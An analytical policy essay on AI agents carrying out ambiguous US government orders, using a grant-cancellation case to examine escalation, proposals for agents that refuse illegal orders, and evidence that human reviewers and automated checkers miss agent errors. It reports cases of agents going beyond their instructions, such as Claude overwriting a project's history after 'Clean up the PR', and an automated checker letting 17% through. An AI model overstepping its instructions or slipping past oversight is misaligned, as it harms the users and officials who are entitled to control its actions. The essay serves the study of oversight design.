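An agent has no career to protect, so it can be built to tell the agency head that her order is unclear when a junior program officer might be afraid to. But British directions carry weight partly because requesting one embarrasses the minister. A permanent secretary therefore saves them for serious cases, and Parliament takes notice. Thirty agents could request thirty directions in a morning. A test used in Northern Ireland could limit the number. The Department of Finance (Northern Ireland)'s *Ministerial Directions* makes the need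 for a direction depend on whether the accounting officer could justify the activity if she had to defend it. If Dana Ruiz, the deputy director for grants, could comfortably defend a reading to a grant holder and a congressional committee, she can settle it herself. Otherwise it should go to the agency head.

### Whose reading binds the agent

Sending a question back to the person who gave the order can hardly obstruct that person, but sending a President's reading to someone else for approval might obstruct the President. The Constitution vests the executive power in a single President, and on one view every official who exercises any of that power must accept the President's reading of an order or a law. The Supreme Court has relied on the fact that only the President and Vice President are elected by the whole nation. Executive Order 14215, from February 2025, applied this view by making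 the legal interpretations of the President and the Attorney General binding on executive branch employees in their official work.

People who hold this view have a real grievance. Rozenshtein, who disagrees with them, recalls Harry Truman's prediction that Eisenhower would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and "nothing will happen." If an agent had to get a career lawyer's approval before following a President's reading, voters would get the lawyer's judgment instead of that of the President they elected. From this standpoint, an agent that refused on its own would be worse, because a private company's training would have shaped the refusal. A President who misreads the law still has to answer to Congress, the courts and the voters.

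*Law-Following AI* proposes instead that agents in high-stakes government roles should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, and should refuse illegal orders even from the top. O'Keefe and his co-authors, like the Lawfare scholars, fear losing human subordinates who can resist an illegal order. An aspiring dictator needs such people to cooperate, but could replace them with agents that considered the law only when it threatened their boss. The article also argues that law is a more legitimate constraint than a developer's own values, because elected legislatures make it and courts settle disputes about it.

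The proposal doesn't settle the hardest question about a vague order, how the agent should decide what the law requires. If the agent relies on its own judgment, it may reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it everywhere at once. It could instead predict what a court would hold, but many rules that bind the executive branch will never come before a court. The agent would also need to leave some ways of influencing the outcome out of its prediction, such as hiding evidence or bribing a judge. The workshop added the question of whether the agent should follow a law's text or its purpose. O'Keefe and his co-authors also ask, without answering, whether a statute requiring law-following agents would intrude on the President's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch.

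They also worry that their own approach could concentrate power. If agents followed the courts, a single district judge might change the behavior of every agent in the government, so they suggest giving such disputes to panels of judges drawn at random from around the country. OLC opinions raise the same concern because they could redirect every agent overnight.

In many cases, the two sides have nothing to fight about. If Readings A and B are both lawful, a believer in presidential control should want the question to go to the issuer, because the alternative is that software guesses. The dispute becomes real when the agency head confirms a reading that the agent or a lawyer considers illegal. The German rule offers a compromise under which the agent records its objection, takes the question up one level and then obeys, unless the act is recognizably criminal or a court has forbidden it.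 (The exception for court orders is an addition to the German rule.)

That compromise can let an agent carry out a serious constitutional violation, as the humanities grants show. McMahon found that those cancellations violated the First Amendment, but viewpoint discrimination is not ordinarily a crime, so an agent under the German rule would have sent the letters once a superior confirmed the reading. The kind of agent *Law-Following AI* describes might have refused, if it had recognized the violation. Anyone who thinks courts can repair such damage quickly enough will prefer the compromise, though these grantees waited more than a year.

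A refusal could at least be narrow. The agent would decline to apply the disputed reading and return the work to officials, who could cancel the grants themselves if they were confident in the reading. They would then be personally responsible for the cancellations. Elected leaders would keep the power to act but lose the speed that made the agent attractive, and some would regard the delay as obstruction too.

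### A model that answers as the President would

Both sides assume that a human gives the reading, but Rozenshtein describes a system that wouldn't need one to. Developers would train a model on a President's speeches, orders and social media posts, and agencies would run their memos and recommendations through it to see whether they matched his preferences. Even a diligent President has time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, but the model could supply his "opinion" on wetlands permits or organic labels. To stop the model drifting, staff would periodically show him a few of its decisions and correct it. Rozenshtein offers this as a warning. He argues that such a system follows from the theory of presidential control, and that the slowness and dissent of a human bureaucracy may protect people from tyranny.

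In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Rozenshtein, Goldsmith doubts that the model would work. He cites a second US military strike on a boat near Venezuela in September 2025, which Trump later said he would not have wanted. Rozenshtein guesses that Trump would have ordered it if he had expected no bad publicity, and concedes that Trump's preferences are unstable and may not exist on some questions. A developer would have to choose whether to train on the President's later statement or on an expert's opinion of what he would really have done.

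Goldsmith also points out that officials learn by deliberating. An interagency meeting may turn up a fact that the President did not know and that a model of his existing views would not contain. Rozenshtein replies that whether government needs that deliberation is an empirical question, and that the model only has to represent the President better than today's officials do. He expects the model to matter most in routine decisions far from the White House, which political appointees rarely look at. Goldsmith suggests that a sensible President might prefer several models, each trained on an expert he trusts, such as the secretary of defense. He also doubts that the government could build any of this within three to five years.

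DiNapoli thinks the greater change will come from information moving up to the President. He expects Presidents to consult a private model in the Oval Office, with separate agents for subjects such as defense or tasks such as legal analysis. A human would still make the decisions, at least formally, but DiNapoli warns that a flattering model could become an echo chamber.

A presidential model could answer the grants question in seconds, at any time. Goldsmith and Rozenshtein argue mainly about accuracy, but even an accurate prediction leaves nobody responsible for the choice. An agency head who says that silent abstracts count has made a decision, and 250 grant holders can challenge it. If a model predicts that the President would say so, he has decided nothing and may never have heard of the grants. Having him review a sample of the answers would not change this much. If the model answered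 10,000 questions a month and the President reviewed 20, he would see one in 500, probably after the letters had gone out.

Goldsmith's best question is why this should count as dictatorship if the President won an election and the model obeys the law. Rozenshtein answers that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that the model will obey the law, and that people should imagine the same tool in the hands of a President they oppose. A simpler answer for a contested reading is that elections make a President accountable for what he decides, but this system would let him disown any result as the model's mistake. An agency could still use such a model for advice. The memo could include the model's prediction, labeled as such, as one piece of evidence about what the issuer wanted, and Ruiz would remain free to reject it.

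### Routing the grants order

The agency head's order is dated 2 March and must be carried out by 1 April. For the table, we assume that Ruiz's delegation includes authority to interpret orders about grants, and that she has named a deputy for when she is away.

| Dispute | Who settles it | If nobody replies |
|---|---|---|
| Does a silent abstract count against a grant? | Ruiz, by 10 March, with facts from program managers | The question goes to the agency head on 11 March, with the number 250 in the first line. The agent sends the 90 undisputed letters and holds the rest. |
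| Does the university's project serve a listed subject? | The program manager, if his delegation covers it. Ruiz, if the answer would change the rule for other grants. | The agent takes that grant out of the batch and asks Ruiz after five working days. |
| Do the statute and grant terms allow cancellation on this ground? | Agency counsel advise. The agency head chooses among the readings they consider lawful. | The agent sends no letters on that ground, including any of the 90 that depend on it. |
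| Do counsel and the agency head disagree about the law, or do several agencies face the same legal question? | OLC, at the general counsel's request | The agent holds the affected letters, and the agency head reports the delay to the White House. |
| Has someone altered the memo, or signed for Ruiz without authority? | The inspector general investigates. Ruiz or the agency head still settles the reading. | The agent holds every letter that relies on the disputed signature. |

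Each request should state the possible readings, the number of grants at stake, and what will happen if no answer comes. The reply should name the chosen reading and the person who chose it. "Proceed" is not enough, because it doesn't specify which list to use.

If nobody has answered by 1 April, the agent reports that it has cancelled 90 grants and that 250 await a decision. An official who dislikes the order could therefore try to save the 250 by ignoring her email, so the question goes to the agency head after a few days. The agency head can end the delay with a one-sentence reply. If she chooses not to send one, the agent has no good reason to assume that she wanted the harsher reading.

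Waiting is the right default for the grants, but not for every order. If the agency head had told staff to keep paying "families in need" after a flood, and nobody would say whether that included families in hotels, stopping the payments could do more lasting harm than continuing them. The agent should keep paying those families, record that no official has confirmed the reading, and send the question to an official again the next morning.

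## Keeping the official's answer from becoming a rubber stamp

Dana Ruiz, the deputy director for grants, must decide by 10 March whether a silent abstract counts against a grant. Whether she spent an hour on the memo or clicked "approve" in four seconds, the file would show the same name and date. Her approval is a rubber stamp if she didn't pay enough attention or have enough information to refuse. An agency that relies on signatures needs some way to identify such approvals.

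### Signs of an empty approval

An agency can measure an official's attention only indirectly, by counting how often she refuses, timing her decisions, and inserting deliberate errors to see whether she catches them.

A low refusal rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping on its own, because an official who carefully checks an excellent agent will also refuse very little. It is more informative when compared with an independent estimate of the agent's error rate. If a second reviewer finds that the agent is wrong about 5% of the grants, and Ruiz refuses 0.5% of all the grants, she is letting through at least nine in ten of the agent's errors.

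Review time is useful only as a minimum. If the memo takes three minutes to read and Ruiz approves it in 20 seconds, she hasn't read it, but twenty minutes may only mean that she left the page open during lunch. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times they had stopped checking its work. One had scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Another said that even a long exchange could be mindless if the human's side was mostly "yes," "no" and requests to fix something.

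Planting errors is the most direct test, because the agency knows the right answer and can count how many errors officials miss. Several of the best experiments on human review use this method.

### How well people check an AI's work

The evidence closest to Ruiz's situation comes from a study of benefits caseworkers. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits a 45-question multiple-choice test on food stamp rules. A control group of 31 worked unaided, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers scripted the suggestions, which let them set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

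The suggestions raised average accuracy from 49% to 70%, but wrong suggestions made caseworkers less accurate. On the questions where the researchers gave wrong suggestions, unaided caseworkers were right 38% of the time, and a wrong suggestion lowered that by 18 percentage points. The drop was largest on the easy questions. Unaided caseworkers got about three-quarters of those right, and a wrong suggestion cut that by about two-thirds.

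The caseworkers could not tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, close to zero. They reported following the chatbot about 70% of the time, and the researchers found no significant difference in how often they agreed with accurate and inaccurate chatbots. The typical time per question was 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 without, so a supervisor timing their work would not have noticed a difference.

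They also rejected correct answers. With a chatbot that was always right, they scored only 65% on the hard questions, although copying every answer would have given them 100%. Walter (2023), a policy brief, describes research in which judges' decisions to overrule an algorithm often harmed defendants. If an agency rewarded officials for refusing more often, many of the extra refusals would be mistakes.

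These caseworkers advise applicants but do not decide claims, and nobody's benefits depended on the test. More than a third failed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept the answers of those who failed in the main results, reasonably arguing that caseworkers get distracted at their desks too.

Officials' opinions of a tool are a poor guide to whether it improves their decisions. Magesh, Martin and colleagues built a system that drafts follow-up questions for Colorado's unemployment insurance adjudicators, who must find out why a claimant left a job (*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, 2026). The adjudicators rated it highly, but in a randomized trial on real past cases, those who used it worked no better or faster than those who had no AI. Similarly, Ruiz might like a well-organized memo that does not improve the decision.

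EU Policy Lab (2025), a team at the European Commission, reported an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that was not designed to be fair as one that was. The team concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice, is less common when experts do familiar work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Most of the nine used online workers or tasks outside the participants' own jobs, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that did not find the bias used experts on familiar tasks. In *What is Human in Judgment?*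 (2026), participants did an identification task and could change their answers after seeing an AI's advice. Those at West Point, the US Army's academy, switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the general public.

The most encouraging result comes from a randomized field trial in child protection, where *Better Together?* (2025) reports that workers and an algorithm together made better and more equitable decisions than either would have made alone. The paper suggests the algorithm may have helped by prompting fuller discussion of the important facts. Ruiz knows her grants, so she will probably do better than an online worker, but it is hard to say how much better, given that the Los Angeles caseworkers had four years' experience on average.

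An official is also more likely to catch a mistake that causes a visible failure. In their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code that failed visibly, or code with a hidden defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects and remained confident, usually after running generic checks that could not have revealed the problem.

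A misread order is hard to spot in an agent's output. Ruiz could read all 340 letters without learning that 250 of them depend on a choice about abstracts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that reviewing an agent's output does not reliably catch its errors.

### What users of coding agents approve

The largest numbers come from programmers. Anthropic's Claude Code has traditionally asked users for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. At some point, 62% of users have switched the prompts off or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands.

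Most commands are harmless, so approving 97% of them might be about right. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

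The decline suggests fatigue, though testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, still only hypothesizes that people read requests less closely as the number grows.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A question about which reading applies is more like a plan than a command, because it comes before the work and covers all of it. This is a hopeful but weak sign for the interpretation memo, since a programmer may reject a plan just because she wants a neater one.

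Anthropic, which sells the product, published these figures to explain why it was making the automated checker the default. Its testers worked in a test environment on code that was not theirs, so a dangerous command put nothing they cared about at risk.

Even flawless data on programmers could not show how officials behave. A programmer may answer hundreds of prompts a day about routine steps, and if she approves a bad one, she usually has to fix the damage herself. Ruiz might get one question in March about 250 grants. Other people would bear the loss, but she would have to sign her name, might consult a lawyer, and could have to explain herself to a congressional committee. These pressures may make her far more careful than the testers. But if the agent sent her 340 letters to approve one at a time, she might well behave as they did. There is also no agreed answer to check hers against,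 because Reading B is not wrong until someone with authority rejects it, whereas a command that wipes a server is dangerous whatever anyone intended.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action still approved 96 of the 238 unrequested ones, or 40%. They spent 142 seconds in all, about eight seconds per action.

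Another group first set standing rules ("allow," "ask" or "never") for four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions sent back to them, so the rules protected them less than deciding every case. Participants in all the groups said they felt well in control. Yan worked alone, the actions were simulated, and recruitment for the group with rules was not fully random, so the comparison between groups is less reliable than the finding that people approve many actions they never requested.

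### Departments that want fewer human reviewers

Will reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called a human in the loop "untenable" at a conference in Washington in October 2026. Rojas said that after the cutbacks the department has neither the staff nor the contractors to check everything, so it should let the tools do the work "and then report back to us". He said agents should have "minimal privileges, minimal role", and that the department should let them run alone only if it has a sound risk framework, has analyzed its networks, keeps exposed systems apart from internal ones, and monitors the tools continuously. He also wants more regulation of AI than he believes the administration favors.

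FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* reports that Ankur Saini, a technology chief for several Transportation Department units, told a conference he sees no option except to take the human out for the most ambitious uses. "Otherwise your human will always be your limiting factor," he said. His argument is about scale. The department's Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking and bus companies, handles about 500,000 inspections a year, oversees about 7 million drivers, and believes many fraudulent carriers escape inspection. Saini would start with low-risk tasks such as asking a carrier for documents, and he limited his proposal to "benign decisions", noting that the government has to be able to explain why it decided something.

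Both men have a point. A review that takes months can harm people as badly as a mistake. Magesh and colleagues note that when unemployment claims surged during the pandemic, the share of payments made on time fell from 90% to 52%. Human decisions aren't a high standard for accuracy, since the same paper cites a finding that 44% of food stamp denials are incorrect. If reviewers catch few errors, removing them may save a lot of time and reduce accuracy only slightly.

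Magesh and colleagues recount that in 2013 Michigan deployed a model to detect fraudulent unemployment claims, and it falsely accused more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines of up to $100,000.

Other officials disagree with Rojas and Saini. Melody Bell of the Energy Department said at the same event as Saini, "We'll never take the human being out of the equation." Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, compared using AI to giving a child a gun and said that "you are still responsible for the consequences."

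Much of Saini's proposal would already satisfy the three duties. A request for documents changes nobody's rights, so an agent could send thousands without asking an official. But if the agent started treating carriers that replied late as fraudulent, it would be interpreting the word "fraudulent", and an official should decide whether that interpretation is right. She would have to decide only once for all the carriers.

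Rojas's safeguards of minimal privileges and network monitoring can stop an agent from reaching systems it shouldn't, but not from cancelling 340 grants on Reading B, which requires only the access the agency gave it.

Whether staff can check every case depends on how many cases there are. Assuming ten minutes per case, checking 500,000 inspections a year would take about 83,000 hours, or the work of about 40 full-time employees. A federal agency could afford that in principle, though perhaps not if it has just cut its staff. Checking 7 million drivers at the same rate would take about 560 employees. At that scale, Saini is probably right that people can check only a sample.

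### Ten hours for 1,200 grants

Spending ten minutes on each of the 1,200 grants would take Ruiz 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. The order gives her less than a month. If she can find ten hours, she could spend 30 seconds on each grant, which is less than the caseworkers in Los Angeles took to answer a multiple-choice question with all the facts on the screen. Instead, she could choose 60 grants at random and spend ten minutes on each.

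The random sample is usually the better use of her time. Suppose the agent has misread 5% of the grants, which is 60 of the 1,200. The chance that a sample contains at least one of them is

chance = 1 − (1 − share misread)ⁿ

where n is the number of grants in the sample. For 60 grants, that comes to 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

| Hours | Grants in the sample | Chance of meeting a misread grant if 5% are misread | If 1% are misread |
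|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 79% | 26% |
| 10 | 60 | 95% | 45% |
| 20 | 120 | 99.8% | 70% |

(The formula slightly understates the chances, since Ruiz would never draw the same grant twice.)

If Ruiz recognizes only half of the misread grants she looks at, the 95% chance of catching one falls to 78%. A sample is also likely to miss rare mistakes, as the last column shows. Even if 60 grants were misread, she would expect to see only three of them in her sample, and the other 57 would still be on the wrong list. So if she finds one, she should stop the batch, work out what went wrong and have the agent redo the whole list, rather than correct that one grant and sign the rest.

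She should sample more heavily from the 250 grants identified in the memo, where the readings differ, because mistakes are more likely there. She might take 40 from that group and 20 from the other 950. If the agent has misread 5% of the 950, those 20 still give her a 64% chance of drawing at least one misread grant.

Checking a sample of grants shows whether the agent applied a reading correctly, but someone still has to choose the reading. If Ruiz approved Reading B without thinking, the agent could apply it perfectly to all 60 sampled grants and her check would find no errors, even if Reading B was wrong. She should settle the reading first. If she spent half an hour on the memo, she would still have time to check 57 of them.

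### Asking for a choice

The simplest remedy is to ask Ruiz how to interpret the directive instead of asking her to approve an action. "Approve cancellation of 340 grants?" invites a yes, but she has to understand "Does a grant fail if its abstract names no priority?" to choose an answer. *From Delegation to Action Approval* likewise suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope before starting, instead of only seeking approval for each step. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, points out that a file can show "forty-seven green lights" from a user without showing where the approved steps lead. Huang favors tools that have the user approve the desired result before work begins.

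A choice can also become an empty formality if the agent puts its favorite first and labels it "recommended", because a tired official is likely to pick that one. The form should therefore list the readings in random order and hide the agent's preference until Ruiz has chosen. In the West Point experiment, participants also gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. That may be one reason so few of them followed bad advice, although the experiment didn't test whether the order mattered. Ruiz could still change her answer after seeing the agent's preference, and the form would record both answers.

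The form also needs a "neither" option, in case the agent has overlooked the right reading. It should not offer "ask me each time", because Yan's participants chose that option for most of their rules and then approved most of the resulting requests.

Ruiz also needs to see what each reading would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of coding agents damaging users' files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the files. A prompt that said only "Apply Reading B" would likewise not show Ruiz the effect on the grants. The form should show ten of the 250 disputed grants next to each reading, with a sentence about each project. If one of the ten is the river flooding study whose abstract describes only an archive, Ruiz may see at once that Reading B is a mistake.

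A program other than the agent should draw the ten examples at random, because an agent that preferred Reading B could pick ten unsympathetic ones. Even a random draw can miss unusual grants. If 5% of the disputed grants share some peculiarity, ten examples have only a 40% chance of including one. The memo's hard case helps because the agent is supposed to look for problems when choosing it.

### Making the official explain

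The agency could also require Ruiz to write a sentence explaining her choice. This would slow her down and give anyone who objects later something to argue with. But an official could easily evade the requirement by having a chatbot write the sentence or by using "consistent with agency priorities" every time. Fox, the DOGE staffer who ran the humanities review, filled a whole column with reasons pasted from ChatGPT. Asking about a particular case, such as why the flooding study should lose its grant, would make evasion harder because a stock phrase wouldn't answer the question.

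The effort has to be the same whichever reading Ruiz picks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions on a labeling task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If Ruiz can accept the agent's reading with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, she is more likely to accept it even when it is wrong.

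Explanations from the agent may also help. Walter describes an experiment in which a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more participants identify the bias. This supports having a memo, although participants who know they are evaluating an algorithm are probably more alert than an official with a deadline.

### Planting errors and limiting questions

The agency could plant errors to find out whether Ruiz's attention is slipping. These should include individual grants on the wrong list and memos that misinterpret the directive. For example, a test memo might count last week's speech among "our priorities", even though the chief of staff has already said the phrase means the January list. The errors must be subtle, because catching one that nearly everybody notices, such as a letter to the wrong university, would prove little.

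A few planted errors give only a rough measure of how well Ruiz checks. If she catches ten out of ten, her real rate of catching errors could still plausibly be as low as 74%. Five planted grants at ten minutes each would also take 50 minutes of her ten hours. The system must remove every planted item before any letter goes out, whatever Ruiz decides, because the agency would struggle to justify cancelling a real grant as part of a test. The agency should tell officials that it runs these tests. If it punishes them for every miss, they will learn to refuse anything unusual, so it would do better to respond to a bad score by cutting the workload.

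Limiting the number of questions a day might also help, though the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. But in Yan's experiment, the people with standing rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 and approved a larger share of the unrequested actions. Fewer questions evidently don't guarantee better answers, at least when there are too few to tire anyone.

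There is no good evidence for any particular limit on how many questions an official should answer a day. An agency might start with ten and adjust the number according to how many planted errors officials catch. A limit does force the agent to put its most important questions first, which discourages over-asking that can bring an office to a halt. The agency also has to decide what happens to questions over the limit. They can wait until the next day or go to a deputy, but if the agent may treat them as approved, the limit allows them to skip review altogether.

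Another AI system can do some of the checking. Anthropic's automated checker did far better than the testers on obviously dangerous commands, and it doesn't get tired. A similar program could confirm that each letter follows from the reading Ruiz chose, but it should not choose the reading. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the checker let 17% through. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the checker treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Ruiz's role is to prevent this kind of mistake about what a vague order means. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems.

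### Taking the blame without having control

A human reviewer who catches no errors can still be useful to an agency, because it can blame her when something goes wrong. In 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The Parliament Magazine recounts that the car alerted its operator to take over 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for her to do anything useful. Prosecutors charged the operator, who had been looking at her phone and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but they did not charge Uber. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the operator's position a "moral crumple zone", because the human absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash.

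The operator was at fault, but the design gave her a job that people do badly. She had to stay alert while the car drove itself and then take over faster than anyone can. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes the equivalent problem with software agents, which may return control to the user only after consequential actions have begun or finished.

Governments sometimes reassure the public in the same way. According to a public register, caseworkers have the final say when they use Avola, a tool that helps them decide who is eligible for benefits. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", because caseworkers may feel obliged to accept output that they and their managers regard as objective. An applicant who is wrongly turned down would then hear that a person had made the decision.

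Michael McDonald, the acting chair of the humanities endowment, was in a worse position than an official who rubber-stamps decisions, because he objected and DOGE sent the letters in his name anyway.

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), holding someone responsible requires that the system's behavior trace back to a human who understood it and could influence it. By that standard, Ruiz is responsible for Reading B if she saw both readings before any letters went out, had time to think, and could refuse without being overruled. If the agency head gave her an hour to approve 340 letters, most of the responsibility belongs to the agency head.

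The agency can make this visible by recording how many questions Ruiz received that day, how long she had, and who set the deadline. It should also protect officials from losing a promotion because they refused in good faith. Some managers will dislike having the workload on file, but the person who decides how much time Ruiz gets currently bears none of the risk when it isn't enough.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, among other things. An official who expects to answer for her choice may therefore read more carefully, provided she has enough time to do so.

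### An official who wants the wrong reading

All of these remedies assume that the official would choose well if she paid attention. Fox paid attention, and he defended his reading under oath, even when it was applied to the film about the Colfax Massacre. If a form had made him choose between a narrow reading and a wide one, he would have chosen the wide one. Seeing ten sample grants would not have changed his mind, since he had already seen hundreds. If he had been required to give reasons, he could have written one for each grant.

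He might even have scored well on a test with planted errors. In an agency whose leaders want the wide reading, whoever decides which answers count as errors will apply that reading, so an official who spared the Colfax film would fail the test.

Measuring how often officials refuse and how long they take can't detect this problem either. An official determined to cancel as many grants as possible might spend hours reviewing lists and send back every one that is too short. She would know exactly what she was approving, so her approvals would not be rubber stamps.

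The form would still take away the excuse the government tried in the humanities case. An official who chose Reading B over Reading A with ten of the affected grants in front of her, and gave a reason in her own words, can't say the computer made the choice. That may deter an official who doesn't want to be identified with it. Only people outside the agency can restrain an official who is proud of her choice, and they can act only if they learn what it was.

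## Keeping the memo under records law

A grant holder who wants to contest Reading B next year will need proof that someone chose it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) could rule for the humanities grantees partly because emails and spreadsheets from the time had survived. The U.S. Federal Records Act governs which documents an agency must create and when it may destroy them. In August 2026 the National Archives, which oversees federal recordkeeping, issued guidance on how the Act applies to AI, but it does not discuss AI agents.

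### What the Act requires

The Act requires agencies to create records as well as keep them. eCFR's *Agency Records Management Responsibilities* (2026), part of the government's online edition of its regulations, restates each agency head's duty to make and preserve "adequate and proper documentation" of the agency's policies, decisions and essential transactions, among other things. Under the eCFR definition, this documentation must include the information needed to protect the legal and financial rights of the government and of people whom the agency's activities directly affect. Those people include the holders of the 250 disputed grants.

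According to eCFR's *Creation and Maintenance of Federal Records* (2026), agencies must also document how they form and carry out basic policies and decisions, including substantive decisions that officials reach orally or electronically. A decision to count an abstract's silence against a grant seems to qualify. Keeping only the cancellation letters would probably fall short, because they do not record that anyone chose between readings. But the regulations leave the form of this documentation largely to the agency, and a two-line email from the agency head might be enough. Existing law therefore does not require a ten-entry interpretation memo, although writing one is a good way to comply.

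The statute, reproduced in GovInfo's *Definition of records*, sets a two-part test for a federal record. First, the agency must have made or received the information under federal law or in connection with public business. Second, the agency must have preserved it, or it must be "appropriate for preservation", either as evidence of the agency's decisions and activities or because its data are valuable.

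The regulations define "made" as the creation of information by agency personnel in the course of their duties, and an AI agent is not personnel. "Received" covers anything the agency accepts or collects in the course of its work, whoever produced it. So even if nobody at the agency made the memo, the agency probably received it when the AI agent saved it in the grants office's files.

The second part makes it harder for an agency to avoid the Act by neglecting its filing, because a document can be appropriate for preservation even if the agency's filing rules don't cover it. The agency makes that judgment itself, so it has some room to be lax, but under the eCFR rules it should treat material as a record when the answer is unclear. PolicyRisk's *Title 44, §3301* notes that all agencies must follow the decision of the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, on whether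 something is a record. The Archivist could therefore settle the status of interpretation memos for the whole government.

### The 2026 guidance on AI

Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (AC 11.2026, 21 August 2026), whether AI material is a federal record depends on what the agency does with it. Using an AI platform does not by itself create a record. The material is more likely to be one if the agency used it in official business, relied on it in a decision, circulated it, integrated it into its systems, controlled it, or needs it for business or legal reasons. Text that sits only on an outside company's platform, such as ChatGPT, is not necessarily "received" until someone captures it in an agency system and uses it officially.

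The guidance treats audit trails the same way. An agency may log everything its employees do in an AI system, but keeping the log there does not make it a record. In one example, a log is probably not a record because the employee, who was researching a white paper with an AI tool and left logging on in case she needed it, changed topic and never used the results. In another, a security department copies an employee's log to investigate misuse, and the copy becomes a record.

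Both examples concern a person using a tool, as do the five common uses the guidance lists: asking research questions, summarizing documents, drafting, summarizing or transcribing meetings, and revising. None involves an agent that acts on its own after receiving an order. The National Archives limits the guidance to "existing" uses and may issue more as others emerge, but agents were already processing requests at the Internal Revenue Service.

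The idea of reliance doesn't clearly cover work done by agents. Under the guidance, AI results are probably not records if the agency never acts on them, which makes sense for a person's unused research. But an agent can write a memo that nobody reads and then send 90 letters based on it. The letters go out in the agency's name, and the memo's interpretation of the directive determines who gets one, so the agency seems to have relied on the memo. A lawyer could argue that only an official can rely on something, and the guidance doesn't rule that out.

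It is also unclear what counts as an "agency system". The guidance treats the AI platform and the agency's systems as separate, which makes sense for a commercial chatbot. But if the agency runs the agent on its own servers, the platform is an agency system too, and the log may already count as integrated.

### Four items from the grants order

For the grants order, the guidance gives fairly clear answers in some cases.

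| Item | Probably not a record if | Probably a record if |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | It stays in the AI system and nobody consults it. | An investigator copies it to check whether the memo came before the letters. |
| Interpretation memo | It stays on the vendor's platform and the agency drops the project. | The agent saves it in the grants file and Ruiz relies on it. |
| Question to the official | The agent drafts it, finds the answer elsewhere and never sends it. | The chief of staff receives it by email. |
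| Official's answer | The official drafts it and never sends it. | She sends it by email and the agent applies it to the grants. |

Some of the raw log should be handled more carefully than the guidance suggests. The sample memo reports that the agent chose Reading A in 22 of 30 runs. If Ruiz relies on that figure at all, the log entries for those runs are part of the evidence for her decision, so the agency should copy them into the file. Most of the log matters much less, such as the 36,000 entries the agent would produce if it opened all 1,200 abstracts in every run.

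Whether the memo is a federal record can depend entirely on where the agent puts it and who reads it. Suppose two agencies receive the same order and their agents write identical memos. At the first agency, the agent saves the memo in the grants file, and Ruiz signs it before 90 letters go out. That memo is almost certainly a federal record. At the second, the memo stays in the vendor's workspace, nobody opens it, and the agent sends the same 90 letters. A records officer could conclude that the agency never received the memo and that no official relied on it. Yet the second memo may matter more, because the agent chose how to read the order and no official there can recall that choice.

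A contract can close part of this gap. Under the eCFR rules, data that a contractor creates for the government's use are federal records if the government receives them or has legal control of them. Agencies must require contractors to deliver the records needed to document the work, and sometimes the supporting data. The contract for a grants agent should state that the agency owns every memo, question and answer, and that the vendor must deliver them. Without such a clause, an agency that wanted few records could leave the memos with the vendor. Doing so might breach the agency's duty to document decisions, but a grant holder would probably find the breach harder to prove than the destruction of a record.

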